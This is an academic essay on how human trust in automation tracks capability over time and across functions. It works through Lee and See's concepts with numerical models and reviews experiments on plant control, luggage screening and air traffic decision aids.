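Whether users are wrong to generalise from one system's failure to another depends on what the systems share. Two advisers with different names and voices may run on the same model, so an error by one is good evidence about the other. Advisers that look almost identical may have been trained by different companies on different data. Users usually see the name and hear the voice, but often cannot find out which model an adviser runs on.

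## Temporal specificity: how quickly trust follows capability

A system's capability can change over time as well as differ between its parts. For example, a sensor may drift out of adjustment until a technician repairs it, or a software update may introduce a bug. Temporal specificity is the degree to which a person's trust follows such changes. In Lee and See's definition, trust with high temporal specificity reflects moment-to-moment fluctuations in capability, while trust with low specificity reflects only long-term changes.

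Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for two kinds of adjustment in trust. One happens over time, as a person watches the automation succeed and fail. The other is a response to a change of situation that affects the automation's capability, and it requires knowing what that effect is. Someone who knows that fog blinds a camera can lower her trust when she sees fog, before the first error, while someone who doesn't know this has to wait for errors. Researchers have mostly modelled the slower adjustment, based on observed performance.

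How trust should adjust also depends on how long a failure lasts. Lee and See call a failure acute if capability later returns to its old level, as after a repair, and chronic if the decline is permanent. Trust falls and then recovers after an acute failure, but with a chronic failure it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

### The time-series model of Lee and Moray

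In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with a simulated plant, operators rated their trust after each of 60 trials, spread over three days. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* recounts, a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after both faults. Lee and Moray described these ratings with a time-series model, which predicts each value in a sequence partly from earlier values. In simplified form,

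trust now = *φ* × previous trust + effect of the plant's output + effect of faults + random variation.

The number *φ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of old trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If a fault lowers trust by 20 points and *φ* is 0.5, trust is still 10 points lower one trial later and 5 points lower the trial after that. The effect fades exponentially, and the time constant is the time in which trust completes about 63% of its adjustment. Lee and See identify the time constant with temporal specificity, so a shorter time constant means higher specificity.

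The model includes only one previous trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that Lee and Moray also tried including earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit. Operators' previous level of trust already contained the effects of older faults, so this result doesn't mean that they forgot the earlier trials. Raeth and Reising used a weighted average of several past trials in their own model of fighter pilots, but they based this change on their reading of the literature, without new data to support it.

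The 60% to 86% of variance that Lee and See report for the time-series equation is variance in reliance, not trust, although readers could easily mistake it for the fit of the trust model because it follows a description of how trust changes. Lee's dissertation gives the range as 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers, which he predicted from trust, self-confidence and individual biases. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, add that use of the automation also depended on previous use. People tend to stay in the control mode they are already in, so a model with these predictors could fit well whether trust changed quickly or slowly. The percentages therefore support the idea that trust helps to predict reliance, but they are little evidence of how quickly trust changes.

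### A first-order rule

A simpler version of the model shows what the speed of trust means in practice:

new trust = old trust + *a* × (capability − old trust).

Here *a* is the share of the gap between trust and capability that a person closes on each trial, and it equals 1 − *φ*. Gao and Lee use the same rule but add random variation and replace capability with the operator's belief about it.

Suppose a person's trust matches an aid's capability at 90. Capability then falls to 50 for five trials and returns to 90.

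| Trial | Capability | Trust if *a* = 0.2 | Trust if *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| 2 | 50 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 50 | 70.5 | 50.3 |
| 4 | 50 | 66.4 | 50.1 |
| 5 | 50 | 63.1 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 90 | 68.5 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 90 | 72.8 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 90 | 76.2 | 89.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 79.0 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 90 | 81.2 | 90.0 |

With *a* = 0.8, trust is within 2 points of capability after two trials. With *a* = 0.2, trust takes about three trials to close half the gap, so it is too high throughout the bad period and too low afterward.

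This delay affects reliance. Suppose the person is right 75% of the time on her own, knows this, and uses the aid whenever she trusts it more than herself. If *a* is 0.2, she uses the aid for the first three bad trials and avoids it for the first three good ones, so she makes six wrong choices in ten trials. If *a* is 0.8, she makes two. Lee and See warn that poor temporal specificity acts as a time delay and makes reliance unstable, and this example is a mild case.

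How quickly trust adjusts is separate from how well calibrated it is. In the rule, trust always moves towards the true capability, but the time-series model does not require this. A person whose trust settles 15 points below the true capability may still adjust as quickly as anyone else.

### Following luck

In the table, the person observes the aid's capability on every trial, but users of a decision aid normally see only whether a recommendation was right. The rule can represent this with 100 in place of capability after a right recommendation and 0 after a wrong one. An aid that is right 90% of the time will sometimes fail by chance. When it does, trust drops from 90 to 72 if *a* is 0.2, and to 18 if *a* is 0.8, even though the aid is as capable as before.

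In the long run, trust in this aid fluctuates around 90 with a standard deviation of

30 × √(*a* / (2 − *a*)),

where 30 is the standard deviation of the single outcomes. This is 10 points for *a* = 0.2 and 24 for *a* = 0.8.

The best speed therefore depends on how often capability really changes. Suppose capability switches between 90 and 50 at regular intervals. The next table shows the typical difference between trust and capability (root mean square), including the effects of delay and chance fluctuation.

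| Speed of trust | Capability switches every 10 trials | Every 20 trials | Every 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.8 | 33.8 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| *a* = 0.2 | 20.5 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| *a* = 0.05 | 20.4 | 19.8 | 10.8 |
| Trust fixed at 70 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

A person with *a* = 0.8 does worse in every column than someone who never adjusts. Slow adjustment is best when capability rarely changes. When capability switches every ten trials, no value of *a* beats leaving trust at 70, because ten right-or-wrong outcomes contain too little information.

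Using the time constant to measure temporal specificity is a problem because Lee and See's definition concerns fluctuations in capability. If a person's time constant is very short, their trust may mostly be following chance successes and failures.

Better information can help trust adjust faster without becoming more erratic. Gao and Lee tested their model on an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated plant. Some heard a continuous sound linked to the plant's state, and others heard unrelated noise. When the automation failed, trust had less inertia in the group that heard the informative sound. In the model, with settings chosen to match the data, an operator's belief closed half of its gap to true capability at each step with the informative sound, compared with a tenth with the noise. Trust also had less random variation with the informative sound.

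### Inertia

Inertia is the tendency of trust to keep reflecting the past after capability has changed. In the first of Lee's four experiments, the effects of both temporary and continuous faults on trust were spread over several trials. Gao and Lee report that *a* = 0.5 fitted the trust data from an earlier study with similar tasks, and they use this value in their own model.

Their data don't determine the value of *a* precisely. In the condition they used for comparison, the model accounted for 79% of the variance in reliance when *a* was 0.5, 77% when it was 1, and 38% when it was 0, where trust does not depend on the automation's capability. Trust evidently has to respond to capability for the model to fit well, but almost any fairly fast response may be enough. Even when *a* is 1, some delay remains in the model, because belief also takes time to catch up with capability.

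Reliance has its own inertia. In the same experiment, participants tended to spend either all or none of a trial under automatic control. Gao and Lee explain this by proposing that an operator changes mode only when the difference between her trust and her self-confidence passes a threshold. Her trust can then decline for several trials with no visible effect before she suddenly takes over. A researcher who recorded only when she switched would mistake some of the delay caused by the threshold for a slow change in trust.

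Other findings don't fit a rule in which trust always closes the same share of the gap. Lee and See cite evidence that trust falls steeply once reliability drops below some level, with estimates ranging from 90% to 60%. A small fault with unpredictable results can also damage trust more than a large, constant one. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, trust changed little with experience, except that it fell after signs of incompetence.

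The direction of change may matter too. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that trust stayed higher when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and improved. Lee and See use the term hysteresis for a delay that depends on the direction of change. A single time constant can't describe trust that shows hysteresis, because it might, for example, take three trials to fall and twenty to recover.

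### Do failures count more than successes?

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* measured how single outcomes affected 75 people's trust in an aid. On each of 40 trials, a participant chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

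| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The researchers compared failures with successes in cases where the participant's own answers were the same. Failures changed trust 3.1 times as much as successes when both of the participant's answers were right, and 2.6 times as much when both were wrong. This agrees with earlier studies, such as a 2012 experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which trust fell sharply after one or two failures among about 20 successes.

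But the first-order rule produces a similar difference without giving failures any extra weight. Average trust at the end of the experiment was about 71 across the three levels of reliability. From 71, a success moves trust towards 100, which is 29 points away, while a failure moves it towards 0, which is 71 points away. With the same *a* for both, a failure changes trust 2.4 times as much. Most of the asymmetry could therefore arise because trust was already fairly high.

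For trust to stay level when an aid is usually right, a failure has to lower trust by more points than a success raises it. If an aid is right 80% of the time, there are four successes for every failure, so each failure has to lower trust by as much as four successes raise it. Otherwise trust would drift upwards.

There is also evidence against this explanation. Under the rule, a success should add less trust when the aid is more reliable, because trust is then closer to 100, but the researchers found no significant effect of reliability on the adjustments. Final trust was also lower than reliability, averaging 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. If the ratings are comparable with percentages and had settled by then, failures had about 1.4 to 2 times the weight of successes, which is still a bias but a smaller one than the raw changes suggest.

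The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how quickly trust changes. A loss of 4 points from about 71 corresponds to an *a* of roughly 0.05, a tenth of the value that Gao and Lee used for the plant. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. A plant operator can watch a controller throughout a trial and see how large its error is, while a participant in the picture task learned one bit of information about the aid each time.

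Trust in the picture task also depended on more than the aid's capability. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 5.0 points if it led a participant to abandon a right answer, but by only 3.7 if the participant kept the right answer. The researchers call this difference outcome bias, because the recommendation was equally wrong in both cases. Correct advice also raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points compared with 1.2). This second difference may be reasonable, because getting a picture right when the participant got it wrong is some evidence that the aid can handle hard cases.

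### People whose trust moves differently

Averages can hide considerable differences in how people adjust their trust. Chung and Yang call the largest of their three groups "Bayesian decision makers" because its members' trust developed much as the researchers' model predicts.

In that model, trust changes more slowly as experience accumulates, because each new outcome makes up a smaller share of the running totals. Suppose a person gives every outcome a weight of 1 and starts with totals of zero. After 10 trials with an aid that is right 90% of the time, five trials at 50% would lower her trust from 90 to about 77. After 100 trials at 90%, the same five trials would lower it only to about 88.

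This is sensible if capability never changes, since old evidence is then as useful as new evidence. If capability does change, a long record of good performance makes a person slow to notice, so her temporal specificity gets worse with experience. Chung and Yang could not observe this decline because their detector's reliability never changed. A first-order rule avoids it because its *a* stays the same, which gradually reduces the weight of old evidence.

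For the disbelievers, whose trust stayed low, the average weight of a failure was about 15 times that of a success (6.48 compared with 0.43). They checked the detector's recommendation themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% and 54% for the other two groups. This checking lowered their scores on the tracking task without significantly improving their detection of threats. The oscillators' trust was volatile even though the detector's capability did not change, so their volatility was not temporal specificity.

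Chung and Yang describe a study by Liu and colleagues that instead divided people into a confident group and a sceptical one. The confident group started with higher trust, lost it more slowly after a violation and recovered more of it. If such types are stable, a designer might want to identify them in advance. Chung and Yang predicted a person's type from seven personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. Assigning every participant to the largest group would have been equally accurate, but would not have identified any disbelievers or oscillators.

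### Distrusted automation goes unobserved

Trust can't follow capability that a person doesn't observe. With some automation, people can observe capability only by using it, as with a pump controller or, in Gao and Lee's example, the sorting function of a photocopier. A person who distrusts such automation and stops using it also stops learning about it, so the feedback loop between trust and reliance can sustain her distrust.

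In the first-order example, the person with *a* = 0.2, who is right 75% of the time on her own, took over when her trust fell to 70.5 on the third bad trial. If she can still observe the automation, she sees it recover and returns to it after trial 8. If she can't, her trust stays at 70.5 however good the automation becomes.

Chance failures alone can cause this, even when capability is constant. Suppose she starts with a trust of 90 in automation that succeeds 90% of the time, and sees only success or failure. There is a 27% chance that the automation fails within her first three uses, in which case her trust drops below 75 and she gives up. Later, two failures in a row would always make her give up, and these would take about 110 uses to occur on average. If *a* were 0.8, she would give up at the first failure. In each case she rejects automation that performs 15 points better than she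 does.

Too much trust is easier to correct than too little, because a person who uses bad automation keeps getting evidence that it is bad, as long as she checks the results.

Lee and See suggest that this loop may be one reason trust did not fully recover in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment when the automation became more reliable. They also connect it with operators' tendency to settle into fully automatic or fully manual control. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because lack of observation can't explain why trust stayed low among Chung and Yang's disbelievers, who learned after every trial whether the detector had been right, whether or not they had followed it.

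People may also escape this loop on their own. Lee and See mention that operators sometimes knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. In Gao and Lee's model, when operators can't observe the automation, their belief about it drifts back towards their initial belief. An operator who was optimistic at first might therefore eventually try the automation again, while one who was sceptical would have no reason to. Decision aids are less prone to this loop than controllers if users can see the recommendations they ignore and later find out whether those were right.

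### How often to measure trust

A single questionnaire at the end of an experiment, still the most common method according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, cannot show how quickly trust changes. Ratings before and after a fault are not enough either. In the first-order example, ratings before trial 1 and after trial 10 would be 90 and 81 for the slower person and 90 and 90 for the faster one. They would miss the drops in between, to 63 and 50 respectively.

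Researchers need several ratings within one time constant, which for *a* = 0.2 is about 4.5 trials. In practice this means asking after every trial, as Lee and Moray did. Manzey and colleagues asked five times in a whole experiment, which was enough to show a sharp fall in trust but not its course. The length of the time constant in minutes varies greatly with the task. In the picture experiment, trials lasted about 13 seconds for most participants, so the time constant was about a minute. In the plant experiment that Gao and Lee modelled, trials lasted four minutes, so it was about 18 minutes.

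The number of ratings matters as well as their spacing. If a person's trust follows a simple time-series model with no measured outside influences, the standard error of an estimate of *a* from *n* ratings is roughly

√(*a*(2 − *a*) / *n*).

For *a* = 0.2, the standard error is 0.09 with 40 ratings and 0.06 with 100. Forty ratings are enough to distinguish a person whose trust adjusts slowly from one whose trust adjusts quickly, but not to distinguish an *a* of 0.2 from 0.3. Careless ratings make trust appear to adjust faster than it does, because random jumps resemble quick adjustments. If people place the slider near its last position out of habit, trust appears to adjust more slowly than it does.

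Capability also has to change during the experiment, and stay changed for long enough. Fourteen trials separated the two pump faults in Lee and Moray's experiment. With *a* = 0.2, only 4% of the first fault's effect on trust would have remained by the second fault. With *a* = 0.05, almost half would have remained, and the two effects would have overlapped. To detect hysteresis, researchers need changes in both directions. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed the reliability of an aid for identifying colours over 300 trials, raising it from 50% to 100% for one group and lowering it for another.

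## How resolution and specificity depend on each other and affect reliance

Low specificity often looks like low resolution, which casts doubt on Lee and See's treatment of calibration, resolution and specificity as separate properties. Their claim that trust with all three can reduce misuse and disuse is also open to doubt, because even trust that matches capability perfectly is only one of several influences on what a person does.

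### Whether specificity is resolution under another name

If an operator trusts a control-room program's alerts and diagnoses equally, although the alerts are right 95% of the time and the diagnoses 65%, her trust has low functional specificity. It also has poor resolution on Lee and See's graph, where the two functions would be 30 points apart in capability but at the same level of trust. Similarly, trust that stays at 70 while capability moves between 50 and 90 lacks temporal specificity and also fails to differentiate levels of capability. Specificity could therefore be just resolution applied to different parts of a system or different moments.

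Resolution concerns how closely trust varies with capability, while specificity concerns what the trust is about, which Lee and See call the "focus of trust". For example, suppose a program's alerts and diagnoses are both right 90% of the time, operators need them equally often, and four operators trust both at 90. The diagnoses then drop to 70%, so the program as a whole drops to 80%. The last column assumes that each operator is right 85% of the time when working alone, knows this, and follows a function only if she trusts it more than herself.

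| Operator | Trust in diagnoses afterwards | Trust in alerts afterwards | Her overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 70 | 90 | 87.5% |
| H | 86 | 90 | 80% |
| J | 80 | 80 | 85% |
| K | 90 | 70 | 77.5% |

G gets everything right. H blames only the correct function, so her trust is specific, but its resolution is poor because it falls by only 4 points when capability falls by 20. J's trust falls exactly as far as the program's overall accuracy, so she would be good at telling better programs from worse ones. But her trust is not specific, because she also lowers it for the alerts.

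K blames the alerts for the errors of the diagnoses, so she trusts the alerts less than the diagnoses by the full 20 points when she should trust them more. Her trust is specific by one of Lee and See's descriptions but not by the other. They first define specificity as the degree to which trust is associated with a particular component, which fits K's trust. They then write that trust with high functional specificity reflects the capabilities of particular subfunctions, which K's trust does not. The second description makes the objection stronger because it requires trust to follow capability to some degree, whereas the first keeps specificity separate from resolution.

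The first reading seems preferable, but it implies that specificity alone does not guarantee anything good. K does worse than J, who does not distinguish the functions at all.

Specificity and resolution are distinct but not independent. Suppose a supervisor oversees three programs with two functions each. The functions are right 45% and 75% of the time in the first program, 55% and 85% in the second, and 65% and 95% in the third. She trusts the programs at 60, 70 and 80, which matches each program's overall accuracy, but she doesn't distinguish between their functions. The slope and correlation of her trust with capability are both 1 across the three programs, but across the six functions the slope is 0.23 and the correlation is 0.48.

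Her trust can't vary within a program because its only object there is the whole program. When the parts differ in capability, full resolution at a given level of detail therefore requires specificity at that level, though H shows that specificity alone is not enough. A claim about someone's resolution is also incomplete unless it says whether the levels of capability belong to programs, functions or situations.

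Resolution and temporal specificity overlap most when temporal specificity concerns changes of situation. User A trusts the luggage program less with crowded bags, and this adjustment to the situation also makes A well resolved. The two properties still differ in timing. A screener might state the right level of trust for each kind of bag when asked in a quiet moment, yet take several bags to notice that crowded ones have started to arrive. Her answers would show full resolution, but ratings taken after every bag would show a delay.

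Distinguishing the terms is useful mainly because the faults need different corrections. H has to learn how bad the diagnoses have become. J would benefit from a separate record for each function, and K has to find out which function made the errors.

### The argument from trust to reliance

Lee and See write that good calibration, high resolution and high specificity "can mitigate misuse and disuse of automation". They don't set out the argument step by step, but their model suggests these premises:

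1. Trust guides reliance, so a person tends to follow an aid when she trusts it more than herself.
2. If her trust is well calibrated, well resolved and specific, it matches what the aid can do in the case at hand.
3. She judges her own ability in that case correctly.
4. She should rely on the aid when it would do better than she would, and otherwise not.

If all four premises hold, she will tend to rely on the aid when she should. The third is easy to overlook because it isn't about trust in the aid.

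Some experimental evidence supports the first premise. In a 2000 study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator but was actually the same controller. Lee and See report that trust predicted delegation to the automation better than delegation to the supposed human.

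Some researchers build the fourth premise into the meaning of appropriate trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) collects definitions from the literature. One definition is that people working with a robot have appropriate trust when they give it the tasks it performs better or more safely and keep the tasks it performs poorly. This makes the step from appropriate trust to appropriate reliance true by definition, so no experiment could test it.

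*The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) makes a stronger claim than Lee and See's "can mitigate": when trust corresponds exactly to a system's capabilities, there is neither misuse nor disuse. The luggage example shows why the weaker wording is safer.

### When telling conditions apart pays

The luggage program is right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time with four equally common kinds of bag. Suppose a screener working alone is right 65% of the time with every kind. If she always follows the program, she is right 75% of the time. If she follows it except with the most crowded bags, where she is better, she reaches

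(65 + 70 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 76.25%.

Selective reliance raises her accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, or one more correct decision in every 80 bags. If she is right only 55% of the time when working alone, the program is more accurate than she is on every kind of bag, so she gains nothing by telling the kinds apart.

In general, if *r* is the program's accuracy with a kind of bag and *h* is the screener's own accuracy, then

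gain = mean of max(*r*, *h*) − max(mean of *r*, *h*).

The first term is her accuracy if she always makes the better choice. The second is her accuracy if she picks one policy, either always following or never following. For this program, the gain is zero when *h* is 60% or less or 90% or more, and it peaks at 5 points when *h* is 75%. The alerts and diagnoses follow the same pattern.

The next table applies this to the five luggage users and to F, whose trust changes too much. Each user follows the program only when their trust in it exceeds their own accuracy.

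| User | Accuracy if right 55% alone | If right 65% alone | If right 75% alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (calibrated at every level) | 75% | 76.25% | 80% |
| B (same trust everywhere) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C (compressed) | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| D (15 points too low) | 70% | 71.25% | 75% |
| E (out of order) | 75% | 73.75% | 80% |
| F (overreacting) | 73.75% | 76.25% | 80% |

D's trust equals D's own accuracy for one kind of bag in each column. If D followed the program in those ties, each of D's figures would be 3.75 points higher.

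C ranks the bags correctly, but this makes no difference when C is right 65% of the time working alone, because C's lowest level of trust is 70.5 and C therefore follows the program with every bag, as B does. When C is right 75% of the time working alone, the same narrow range of trust includes the point where C should switch, and C does as well as A. E's mistakes are harmless in that column because E confuses only kinds of bag that call for the same decision. In the middle column, they leave E 2.5 points below A.

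For a yes-or-no choice, then, trust only needs to be on the correct side of the person's own ability. Calibration at every level ensures this if the person knows that ability, but many kinds of faulty trust meet the condition too. In the last column, E's trust is 10 points wrong for every kind of bag, yet E commits neither misuse nor disuse. This is another reason not to be surprised by the weak relationship Merritt and colleagues found between calibration and performance.

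The same reasoning suggests correcting people only when their reliance is wrong. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Okamura and Yamada that did this. Participants saw a cue if they relied on a system while its accuracy was low, or didn't rely on it while its accuracy was high. These participants outperformed those who received continuous information about the system's performance.

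So far the screener has been equally good with all bags, but crowded bags are probably harder for her too. If she is right 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of the time with the four kinds, the program is always 10 points better, so she should always follow it, and knowing how its accuracy varies doesn't help her. Now suppose the program is right 75% of the time with every kind of bag, while she is right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Relying on it selectively, for only the first two kinds, raises her accuracy from 75% to 80%. To do this she has to resolve differences in her own ability, since the program's accuracy doesn't vary.

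### Where trust and reliance part

Errors about one's own ability can undo the benefit of perfect trust. Suppose A is right 65% of the time but believes it is 85%. A then follows the program only with the emptiest bags and is right 71.25% of the time. B, whose trust has no resolution but who judges their own accuracy correctly, is right 75% of the time.

Lee and See cite a 1996 comparison by Riley in which students had more self-confidence than pilots and were less inclined to give tasks to automation. The students also tended to distrust the automation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their reluctance came from self-confidence. Low self-confidence does not always lead people to rely on automation. In a 1999 driving study by Lee, Gore and Campbell, workload increased for drivers who trusted neither automated hazard signs nor themselves.

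Two other findings suggest that a better opinion of an aid may not change behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though they tended to say they preferred the automated ones.

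A high workload can make people rely on an aid whatever they think of it. Guznov and colleagues found in 2015 that a higher workload led to more reliance, and Wischnewski and colleagues warn that participants who rely heavily on an aid may simply want less work. If A is right 75% of the time alone but is too busy to inspect any bags, A follows the program throughout, and A's accuracy drops from 80% to 75%. This isn't necessarily misuse, because following the program with every bag is the right choice if haste would reduce A's own accuracy to 55%.

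Time and effort matter in a similar way. Lee and See note that automation takes effort to set up. The fourth premise therefore needs a qualification, because an aid that performs slightly better may not be worth the trouble of using. An operator may also intend to rely on automation but set it up wrongly. For some emergencies, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh proposed giving automation the final authority because a person would have no time to act. The operator would then not choose whether to rely on the automation, so trust could not affect that choice.

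The argument also depends on people being able to rely on an aid as selectively as they trust it. Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish cooperation, where a user can accept or reject each piece of advice, from delegation, where the user must accept or reject the whole system. If screeners must decide at the start of a shift whether the program will handle every bag, A and B make the same decision because their average trust is the same.

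Misuse can decrease without any training in when to trust the automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants in a flight simulation monitor an automated engine display while they tracked a target and managed fuel. In one condition, participants did the monitoring task manually for ten minutes, and afterwards they were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures. Lee and See present this as a way to reduce overtrust, but practice with the display might explain the improvement equally well.

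These exceptions don't contradict the claim as Lee and See stated it. Better trust removes one cause of bad reliance, but how much this helps depends on the person's own ability and on their freedom to choose.

### The terms in later reviews

Later reviewers have written far more about calibration than about resolution or specificity. Mehrotra and colleagues examined 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. They credit Lee and See with the first conceptual model of how calibration, resolution and capability together define appropriate trust, but they collect definitions of neither resolution nor specificity. The most common terms in their collection were calibrated trust (16 papers), appropriate reliance (eight) and warranted trust (six).

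Their own definition is an equation in which trust is appropriate when a person's belief-based trust in an agent equals the agent's actual trustworthiness. As written, it has one value for the person and one for the agent, so user B would satisfy it with an average trust of 75. Excluding B would require applying the equation separately to each function and situation. Lee and See's other two terms, resolution and specificity, would then describe ways the equation can fail to hold.

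Some of the definitions in their table still include the idea of resolution. In a study of a smart-home application, appropriate trust meant that people trusted the system more when it behaved correctly and less when it behaved incorrectly. This definition requires trust to follow differences in capability, though it doesn't use the word "resolution".

Wischnewski and colleagues, who don't use the word either, conclude that people distinguish more reliable systems from less reliable ones, but often not enough. Some of the studies they surveyed found too much trust in systems of low reliability and too little in systems of high reliability, which is C's compressed pattern. They also describe an experiment by Holländer and colleagues that bears on functional specificity. People trusted a subsystem of an automated vehicle more than the whole vehicle, and trusted the whole less after the subsystem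 failed.

Lee, one of the originators of the 2004 terms, has moved further away from them. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that the focus on calibrating trust has neglected how people and increasingly capable automation affect each other, along with outcomes such as cooperation and resilience. In their view, the goal is to support a process of trusting rather than to maximise trust or even calibrate it. Automation would support this process through "responsivity", which is roughly its capacity to respond to the people who work with it.

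Responsivity challenges an assumption behind the 2004 graph, which treats capability as a given quantity that trust should match. Suppose a scheduling program asks a dispatcher about her priorities and improves its plans as she answers. Its performance depends partly on how she works with it, so there is no level of capability fixed in advance for her trust to match. But she still has to know which plans are likely to be weak, so her trust needs to differ between plans. Responsivity therefore seems to be an additional aim rather than a replacement for matching trust to capability.

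Baltes and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of research on AI coding assistants, keep all three terms and repeat the claim that they can mitigate misuse and disuse. They criticize some studies for treating trust as the rate at which programmers accept generated code. They note that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants and use them anyway, which is hard to explain if acceptance is the same as trust. An acceptance rate also combines all of a programmer's decisions into a single figure, so it doesn't show whether someone who accepts 40% of suggestions is choosing the best 40% or the worst, or is much more careful with database queries than with comments.

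## Decision aids whose reliability depends on the situation

A conflict-detection program warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Such a program may work very well while aircraft follow their flight plans and much less well when some of them don't. Many decision aids are likewise good in some situations and poor in others. A user who knows what to look for can often tell which situation she is in.

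As with user B and the luggage program, no single level of trust fits both situations, and trust that matches the overall record is furthest off in the rarer one. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time when both aircraft are on their flight plans, and 60% of the time in the one case out of ten when one of them has left its plan. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. A controller whose trust matches that figure trusts the program 3.5 percentage points too little in the common situation and 31.5 points too much in the rare one.

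Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share decisions with controllers. A reliable aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload, but when the aid was inaccurate, they detected one particular conflict better without it.

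Reliability can also change by degrees. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, studied air traffic tools that depend on predictions of where an aircraft will be and when. Errors in the wind forecast make these predictions less accurate. But a slightly wrong arrival time is still useful, so classing each prediction as right or wrong makes little sense. Hunt argues that controllers need to adjust their expectations of such tools at the start of every shift.

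### Telling users when an aid is weak

The simplest remedy is to tell people where the aid does badly. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tried this with air traffic controllers in a real-time simulation. The controllers used a tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. It was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in Free Flight scenarios, where certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans. One group learned in a brief training beforehand that the tool would be less reliable in these scenarios.

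The trained controllers trusted the tool less in Free Flight than the untrained ones did. Lee and See include this kind of adjustment to a changed situation under temporal specificity, and the controllers didn't have to wait for errors to make it.

Training did not improve overall performance. The trained group reported more conflicts, but some of the additional reports were false alarms, and Masalonis describes the change as a shift in bias. Such a shift can happen without people getting better at telling conflicts from non-conflicts. The two luggage screeners with the same *d′*, for example, differed only in how readily they gave high ratings. A controller might still prefer to report more conflicts, because missing one is far more dangerous than checking a pair of aircraft unnecessarily, but the extra checks take time.

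Training also made the controllers more likely to accept the tool's judgements without question, according to a new questionnaire about how they used its information. This is a surprising effect for a warning to have, though Masalonis notes that the acceptance was generally appropriate. People who know where a tool is weak may feel safer relying on it elsewhere. Lee and See cite a similar finding by Riley (1994) that people rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. But Masalonis's result concerns acceptance in general, so it doesn't establish that the trained controllers became more selective.

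Trust and unquestioning acceptance were related only in the untrained group. The trained controllers may have followed the rule they had learned, regardless of how much they trusted the tool. If so, the training changed their trust in the right direction, but their trust did not determine when they accepted a judgement. Lee and See cite work by Masalonis from 2000 as an example of training that makes trust more appropriate. The 2003 experiment supports this but gives no evidence that training improved overall performance.

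A warning can also be useful when it doesn't mention particular situations. Lee and See describe an experiment by Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) in which pilots used a partly reliable predictor of aircraft movements. Knowing that the predictor was imperfect helped the pilots calibrate their trust and divide their attention appropriately between the predictor and the raw data. Such a warning can lower trust to the right average level, but it can't improve resolution by itself because it contains no information about when the predictor will fail. The pilots could make good use of the warning because they could compare the predictor with the raw data. Someone with no other source of information could only trust the predictor less in every situation.

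### A rerouting aid with two algorithms

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) shows in more detail what this kind of training changes. The participants were 16 staff at a US Federal Aviation Administration technical centre who had no experience of managing traffic flow. In each of ten scenarios, they had four minutes to reroute five flights around severe weather. Each flight had six possible routes, whose scores depended on weather, congestion and delay. Participants could look up the details of a route, but each look-up took three seconds, and they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

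In eight of the scenarios, an aid used one of two algorithms to recommend one or three routes for each flight. Algorithm X was reliable for eastbound flights and unreliable for westbound ones, and algorithm Y was the reverse. When the aid was reliable and made one recommendation, it picked the best route for four flights out of five. When it was unreliable, it never recommended the best route. All participants could see the algorithm and the direction of flight before each scenario, but only half received three extra slides and a reference card that explained how the aid's reliability depended on both.

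This pattern was hard to discover without help, because each algorithm was reliable half of the time, and so was the aid in each direction. A participant who perfectly tracked reliability by algorithm alone, or by direction alone, would have found no difference. Feedback after every scenario showed how good the recommendations had been, but the untrained participants said they relied on the aid about equally whether it was reliable or not. The trained participants said they relied on it more when it was reliable.

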